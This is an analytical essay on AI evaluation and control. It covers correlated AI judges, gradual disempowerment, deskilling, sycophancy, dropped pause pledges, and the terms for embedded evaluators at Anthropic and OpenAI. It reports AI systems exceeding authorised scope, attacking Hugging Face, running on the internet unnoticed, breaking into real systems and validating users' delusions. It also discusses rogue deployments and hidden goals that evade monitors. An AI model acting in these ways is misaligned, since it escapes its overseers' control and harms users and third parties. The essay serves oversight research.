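Adding a second AI judge from an unrelated model family can catch more faults than adding a more accurate one that tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If the first judge misses 10% of faults and the second independently misses 15%, together they would miss 1.5%. If the second judge instead misses only 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, together they would miss 5.5%. Evaluators can use the measure developed by Goel and colleagues to estimate that correlation before choosing a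 second judge.

People can also plant known faults and count how many the checker finds, as AuditBench did. If the checker finds 90 of 100 planted faults and 45 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones, as long as the real faults are no harder to find. They may be harder to find, because subtle faults are harder to plant as well as to detect. The checker must also be unable to tell which faults are planted. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their hidden benchmark, using the operating system to block the agents' access instead of trusting them not to look.

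The software that runs the evaluation needs the same protection. The simplest rule would be that a model can't change the code used to test it without approval from an engineer who understands the change. The Opus 4.6 evaluation shows that this rule could be hard to keep near a deadline, because using the model under test may be the fastest way to write the code.

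## Can people come to be controlled by tools that work as intended?

Anthropic's staff were short of time and found Claude Opus 4.6 useful, so they used it to repair the software for testing the model. People can grow more dependent on AI in this way without any model being hostile, as they hand one decision after another to a tool that does what they ask.

### Butler and Winner

The English writer Samuel Butler described the process in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He thought that people drive the evolution of machines by keeping and improving the ones that serve them best, much as natural selection drives the evolution of animals, and that as machines improve, more people spend their working lives looking after them. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, because the machines would need people for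 repairs. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

People who can't give up a tool aren't necessarily its servants. Victorian farmers couldn't have given up the plough, and it would be odd to call them its servants. But Butler saw that people can create this dependence themselves, through choices that each make sense at the time.

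In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political scientist Langdon Winner proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*). He wanted to know whether the requirements of technical systems effectively determine how a society operates, whoever holds office. One way this could happen is "reverse adaptation", his term for people adjusting their goals to suit the means they have, as Mars Hill Audio explains. For example, a school that buys software to mark essays may begin to set the kind of essay that the software marks reliably, although no teacher decided that this kind was best.

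### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep economies, cultures and governments roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need their labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far.

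If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. They also have less bargaining power, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, so if they shrank, companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Competition drives the shift to AI, because a company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

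Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This protects people from poverty, but they now depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. This could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenues and can therefore ignore their citizens.

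The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and the analogy has exceptions. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops depending on its citizens for money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for important work, those people would keep some bargaining power. Voters could also choose to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which did so might fall behind others, but how far would depend on the size of AI's economic advantage.

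Nobody has yet measured such a loss of influence across a whole society. There is more evidence on how individuals hand over their judgement.

### Deferring to advice

People can show automation bias without trusting the machine much, since participants in the annotation experiment described earlier seem to have deferred to it partly to save effort.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines disempowerment as the extent to which a person's beliefs are false, or their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered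 out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

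Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's text word for word, and came back for the next message. The researchers found signs of actual as well as potential harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, and some said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs, and most of them showed no regret.

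These rates are rough. The rating model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated even 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. But the study probably missed many cases of actual harm, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to mention it. It also looked at each conversation separately, while dependence usually develops over many conversations.

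### Losing the skill to judge

People can overrule bad advice only if they can recognise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability. It covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths in the bowel. The centres then performed colonoscopies with or without AI, depending on the date.

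The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

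The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The four centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention because they had got used to being prompted, and a lapse in attention might be easier to reverse.

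The study doesn't show that AI made patients worse off overall, since the software may find growths that doctors miss. But if doctors become worse at finding growths unaided, they also become worse at noticing when the software has missed one.

### Being persuaded

AI can also change what people want or believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling because people can agree with someone without giving anything up.

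A person can be persuaded without being controlled. They may have heard a good argument, and opposing campaigns can use AI too. Control is a greater concern if most people take advice from the same few models. A slant in that advice that swayed 1% of 50 million voters would shift 500,000 votes, even though no single voter would have been obviously manipulated.

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues looked at how Claude might have distorted users' beliefs and found that the most common way was by flattering or validating what they already thought, with outright invention less common. Users typically looked for this agreement and then built on it.

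### When a score becomes the aim

Users tend to like this kind of agreement at the time. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. A developer who trained a model to earn thumbs-up ratings could make it more harmful while its score improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

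Sharma and colleagues tested whether training might already have this effect. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, which Anthropic trains to predict what people would find helpful, honest and harmless. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So the preference model didn't push Claude towards such answers as strongly as raw user ratings might, but it didn't correct the problem either.

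Whoever chooses the test therefore has some influence over what developers build. Most benchmarks measure an AI system working alone, often against a person working alone. Critics argue that this steers developers towards replacing people rather than helping them do better work. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make an economic case for measuring people and AI systems working together. It is unclear how strong the effect of benchmarks is, since companies would have a financial reason to automate work even without them. When AI judges provide the scores used in training, some of the influence over development passes from people to models.

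### Authority to stop, but no alternative

An organisation can depend on AI so heavily that its power to switch a system off becomes almost useless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the organisation may keep legal authority over the system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative.

A hypothetical insurance company receives 10,000 claims a day and employs 250 people, who can each settle 40 a day. It then brings in an AI system, which works well, and after a few years only 25 of those people remain. If the directors now switch the system off, the staff can settle only 1,000 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a day. Hiring and training replacements would take months, and the people who knew how to train them may have left.

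This also changes how much evidence the directors need before they act. Suppose leaving a faulty system running would cost the company £50 million. When the company still had its full staff, switching the system off to investigate would have cost £500,000, so it was worth doing if the chance of a fault was above 1%. With only 25 people left, switching it off would cost £20 million, so the chance of a fault has to be above 40%. An evaluation that found a 10% chance of a fault would once have justified a shutdown but no longer does. The directors therefore have less control, even though the evaluation is as accurate as before and they have the same authority.

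Some AI developers may already have started to depend on their tools in this way. The OpenAI researchers mentioned earlier, who would give up much of their computing power to keep their coding agents, could still work without the agents, but they would lose a lot.

Organisations can make it easier to stop using a tool. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. The fallback must not share the main system's fault, so a second supplier is little help to the insurer if both suppliers run the same underlying model. Keeping 100 trained people instead of 25 would cost more every year, and a competitor without the extra staff could charge less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure.

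### Testing people and AI together

The insurer's model could pass every capability, alignment and safeguard test, so evaluators would have to test the insurer's staff as well.

A better colonoscopy study, for example, could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year. The researchers would occasionally show them recordings in which the software had missed a growth or marked healthy tissue. The share of these errors that the doctors corrected would measure how much they deferred to the software. At the end, all the doctors would take the same test without AI. If those who had used it did worse than the others, that would be much stronger evidence of lost skill than a before-and-after comparison.

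Such tests can also change which system looks best. In this invented example, two AI models each classify 100 scans, with a doctor making the final decision:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when working alone | 90 | 85 |
| Scans it flags as uncertain | 0 | 20, including 12 of its 15 errors |
| Correct after the doctor's review | 90 | 92 |

With Model A, the doctor can't tell which answers to check and accepts them all. With Model B, the doctor accepts the 80 unflagged answers, of which 77 are right, and judges the other 20, getting 15 right. Model A would score higher on a benchmark that tests the models alone, but patients would be better off with Model B. Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in human-AI teams, where making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse.

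A model's effect also depends on how people use it. Chen and Chan (2024) compared people who had a language model write for them with people who used it for feedback on their own writing. Feedback helped non-experts produce work closer to an expert's standard. Having the model do the writing made experts' work worse, because they stuck too closely to its draft. An evaluator who tested only the model could not have predicted both results.

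Testing people takes much longer than testing a model, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time a year-long study ends. Some findings should still apply to the next model, since people's habits change more slowly than software. Developers could save such studies for uses where mistakes are serious and people are supposed to catch them.

Even good team tests wouldn't detect a society-wide loss of influence. To detect one, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These indicators are crude. Laws, for example, were hard to read long before AI. But a government that started collecting the data now would at least have a baseline for measuring later changes.

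### Haven't people always depended on tools?

People have long depended on tools without being controlled by them. Few drivers could find their way across a country by the stars, yet hardly anyone thinks satellite navigation controls them. Sharma and colleagues use the same example to argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on that judgement. Those who see AI as a normal technology would add that societies usually adapt to new tools over decades.

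This is a good reply to Butler, who treated every dependence as servitude. A better test is whether people could reverse the dependence and bear the consequences. They need to be able to replace the tool, overrule it or do without it for long enough to fix a problem, but they don't need to return to life before it. Dependence on satellite navigation passes this test for most purposes, partly because some institutions have worked to keep it reversible. The US Naval Academy, for example, began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015 after dropping it. The insurance company no longer passes, because its trained staff has fallen from 250 people to 25.

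Electricity is a difficult case because no modern country could bear to give it up. But people can replace a failing power station or change supplier, and the grid doesn't recommend what to use the power for. Dependence on AI is more worrying when people have handed over judgement, especially the judgement they would need to decide whether to stop relying on AI. For example, the directors of the insurance company might well ask an AI system whether they could manage without AI.

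How much disruption is acceptable in order to stop a system is partly a political question, because the people who profit from the system and the people who suffer from its mistakes will disagree, but the disruption can be measured. Winner's response to technological dependence, which Penguin Random House's description of his book calls "epistemological luddism", was to disconnect a technology deliberately to learn how people depend on it. The insurer could do this by settling claims without AI for one day every three months. If the staff fell further behind each time, the directors would know, while they could still afford to hire, that they were losing the ability to stop the system.

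## Do evaluation results change what developers do?

The trial days would protect the insurer only if the directors hired more staff after a bad result. AI developers also have to act on their test results, even when that means losing sales or letting a rival get ahead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models after worrying results, but Anthropic also dropped its best-known promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

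### Models that developers held back

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy on cyber risk, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

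In all three cases the developer acted in line with its evaluation results, but that doesn't prove that the results caused the decision. Astra is the strongest evidence that they did, because OpenAI had written down its thresholds before it tested the model. But OpenAI announced the restrictions within weeks of discovering its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it might have been cautious then whatever the tests showed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have suited OpenAI commercially, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority. And Anthropic could still let some organisations use Mythos Preview, so it gave up less than it would have by cancelling the model.

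Famous cases are also poor evidence of how often results change developers' decisions. Suppose tests raise concerns about ten models, and the developers hold back three and release the other seven without mentioning the concerns. Anyone who heard only about the three would think that worrying results usually change decisions, even though they did so only 30% of the time.

Better evidence would come from a developer that announced in advance which result would make it stop, let outsiders see the result, and gave up a lot to keep its word. For several years Anthropic had a policy that might have tested whether it would do this.

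### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards that should accompany them. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

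There is a reasonable case for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. ARC Evals recognised this problem in 2023 and so hoped that competitors would agree on shared thresholds. But the new condition is weakest in a close race. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so under a rule like this neither would pause, even if both found the same danger in their own models.

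A company can therefore withdraw a voluntary promise to act on test results before the promise becomes hard to keep. No public evidence links Anthropic's change to a particular test result, but the timing suggests a possible link because Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached the upper limit of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research abilities.

Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but it still paused some work that summer after its models broke into real systems. A company may thus do more or less than its policy requires. But those pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of Anthropic's work, whereas the old pledge could have stopped a model's development for as long as its safeguards fell short.

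### A result on the threshold

A developer can also leave a commitment in place but argue that it doesn't apply yet. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than the factor of two that would cross its threshold. METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in this version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

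METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

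More measurement might not have settled the matter. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because that interval includes values both below and above two, it's unclear whether the company has crossed that threshold. Whether Anthropic has to respond then depends on whether a plausible crossing is enough or the crossing must be proven.

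METR's verdict on the July models also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it applied to, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

Outside reviews have had a clearer effect on what developers write. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version within three weeks of the original. METR also found the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research inadequate, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Better arguments can inform later decisions, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so neither review could affect the decision to release it.

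### What an outsider needs to reach a finding

If a developer decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, outsiders can check only if they can see the evidence, including evidence from unreleased models. In the document it released with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. People without such data can underestimate the speed-up by more. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

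Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs because a finished model, even an unreleased one, may already have learned to hide its goals. It adds that a third party could review a company's secrets and publish only its conclusion. The third party could also develop expertise in detecting hidden goals and use it at several companies if such assessments became normal practice.

Evaluators also need time. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic's progress, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days and left much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

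Employees can direct evaluators to problems they would never have found in the files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees' reports still need checking. For example, in informal polls at Anthropic, staff using its best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

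Finally, an evaluator has to be free to publish, since otherwise only the company learns the results. Both sides also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may want to keep their test questions from the developer. A test can become useless if it leaks into a model's training data, and keeping it secret may be harder for an evaluator who works on the company's own computers.

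### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about the AI they used internally, in a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

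The exercise assessed whole companies on a fixed schedule, so it could cover models that never reach the public, which release testing misses. Yet OpenAI's agents worked on the internet unnoticed for days that July. A general warning evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, although nobody can know what the companies would have done without it.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the process. Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have revealed that it had taken part. If ten companies joined such a scheme and the two with serious problems dropped out, readers would see eight companies without serious problems and could not tell that the true rate was two in ten.

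The final report didn't need the companies' approval, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat that test as robust formal oversight.

### Amodei's proposal and METR's place inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

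Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already worked with controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

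Talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that METR had started work there. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues in alignment research. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator.

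METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. One of them is the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it may promote SecureBio after its review. A trial period makes sense when a company is sharing confidential information with evaluators it doesn't know, but it also gives new evaluators a reason to please the company.

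### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only while accompanied and using OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

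On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will start with selected training data, intermediate versions of models and records of how OpenAI changed their training.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within the access that the two have agreed.
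- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo will put its argument about training runs into practice. Among other claims, it will examine whether OpenAI's training did, as claimed, avoid rewarding models for subverting their developers, which nobody could establish by testing only the final version.

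Altman had promised access like an employee's, and critics say these agreements fall well short. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, but Transluce can publish what it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

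Contact with employees is particularly limited. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them but isn't on the company's approved list. Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors can read employees' messages to one another on the internal messaging system. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Such a request might lead to an interview, but OpenAI would also learn from it who might be about to say something inconvenient.

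Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and the value of the work, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. These assessors will see far more than earlier outside testers did, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027. But OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

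### Redaction terms compared

Accounts of what Anthropic can redact seem to conflict partly because METR has worked there under two sets of terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study of how fast the company was progressing. That study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. The study began before the embedded programme, under which Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions. The heavy redactions in November are therefore a poor guide to how the newer terms will work.

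News accounts of the newer terms also differ. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as material that Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can base a conclusion on something they have seen even if they can't publish it.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
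|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Sensitive information, and all detail beyond a broad summary | The evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| METR's study of Anthropic's progress | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
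| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrowly defined information, but not findings on risks, incidents or practices | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

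Under a further restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction guards against publishing a misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation when an employee is right.

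Transluce is barred from publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models. This is probably the most serious limit in the table, because those may be the company's most capable models. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is to receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This could improve decisions inside OpenAI even if outsiders can't tell whether it has.

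Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger it describes. The argument also suits a company with trade secrets to protect, and readers can't tell which redactions served which purpose. A regulator or a second evaluator could review the full evidence without publishing it.

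Companies may also want findings delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. But if an assessor finds that a model has dangerous goals, people outside the company may need to know before anyone has a fix.

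### Can evaluators stay independent?

An evaluator can have good access and wide freedom to publish and still be lenient with the company. METR says it relies on good working relationships with developers, and that this affected its Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the silent exit partly for that reason and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. Critics call this risk "capture", meaning an overseer gradually comes to serve the organisation it oversees. This can happen without dishonesty, because an evaluator that needs the company to invite it back has a reason to be tactful.

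METR's record so far is some evidence that developers haven't captured it. It stands by its conclusions. It publicly found in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic's threshold had plausibly been crossed. It has also assessed several Chinese models without their developers' involvement. It could do so because those developers published the weights, but it can't assess an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic without the company's involvement.

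Money creates a similar difficulty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But free work depends on donors, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that evaluation needs a viable business model.

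Alternatively, developers can pay evaluators themselves. Anthropic will directly fund Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as something evaluators need, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a harsh report could still hurt the Accenture managers who run the joint business.

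Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Helping OpenAI's researchers fix models is valuable, but it's a different service from telling the public whether the models are safe.

Rules that protect trade secrets may make evaluators scarcer. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would prevent people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would lower the risk of leaks, but it would partly defeat Apollo's plan to share expertise between companies. METR also has few staff to divide among them.

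The most serious dispute concerns employees who talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and that OpenAI might "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Outsiders can't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true if some conversations with evaluators count as leaks under the company's rules. Either way, employees who believe such a conversation could get them fired will tell evaluators less. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR, which should help, as would the private staff interviews METR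 has proposed.

### What the law requires

Companies can end all of these arrangements, and the law so far gives outsiders only limited power to replace them. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models. The European Commission can also evaluate them and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them within the EU, but it has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

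In the United States, California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. States can still sue after something goes wrong, as California did in November. Its attorney general accused OpenAI of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

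The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of what embedded evaluators do, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no legal penalty for releasing a model against the auditor's advice.

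## Can control be kept with less reliance on evaluation?

Companies can often ignore even accurate test results, so some critics want to base control on something other than evaluation. They propose banning the most dangerous systems, making developers argue in advance that a system is safe, proving mathematically that it can't do certain kinds of harm, or preparing society to cope when AI goes wrong. People seem to need evaluation to control AI whose consequences they can't derive from theory, and each proposal tries to avoid that need in a different way.

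### Banning or pausing development until developers prove safety

Gabriel Alfour, who advises the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluation does more harm than good. He also co-founded Torchbearer Community, which prepares people to engage with politicians about AI safety. Evaluators' plans depend on a law that makes companies accept independent audits and act on bad results. Alfour says no such law exists, and that evaluation draws money and attention away from campaigning for one. He also objects that evaluators rely on AI companies for access and have close social ties to their staff.

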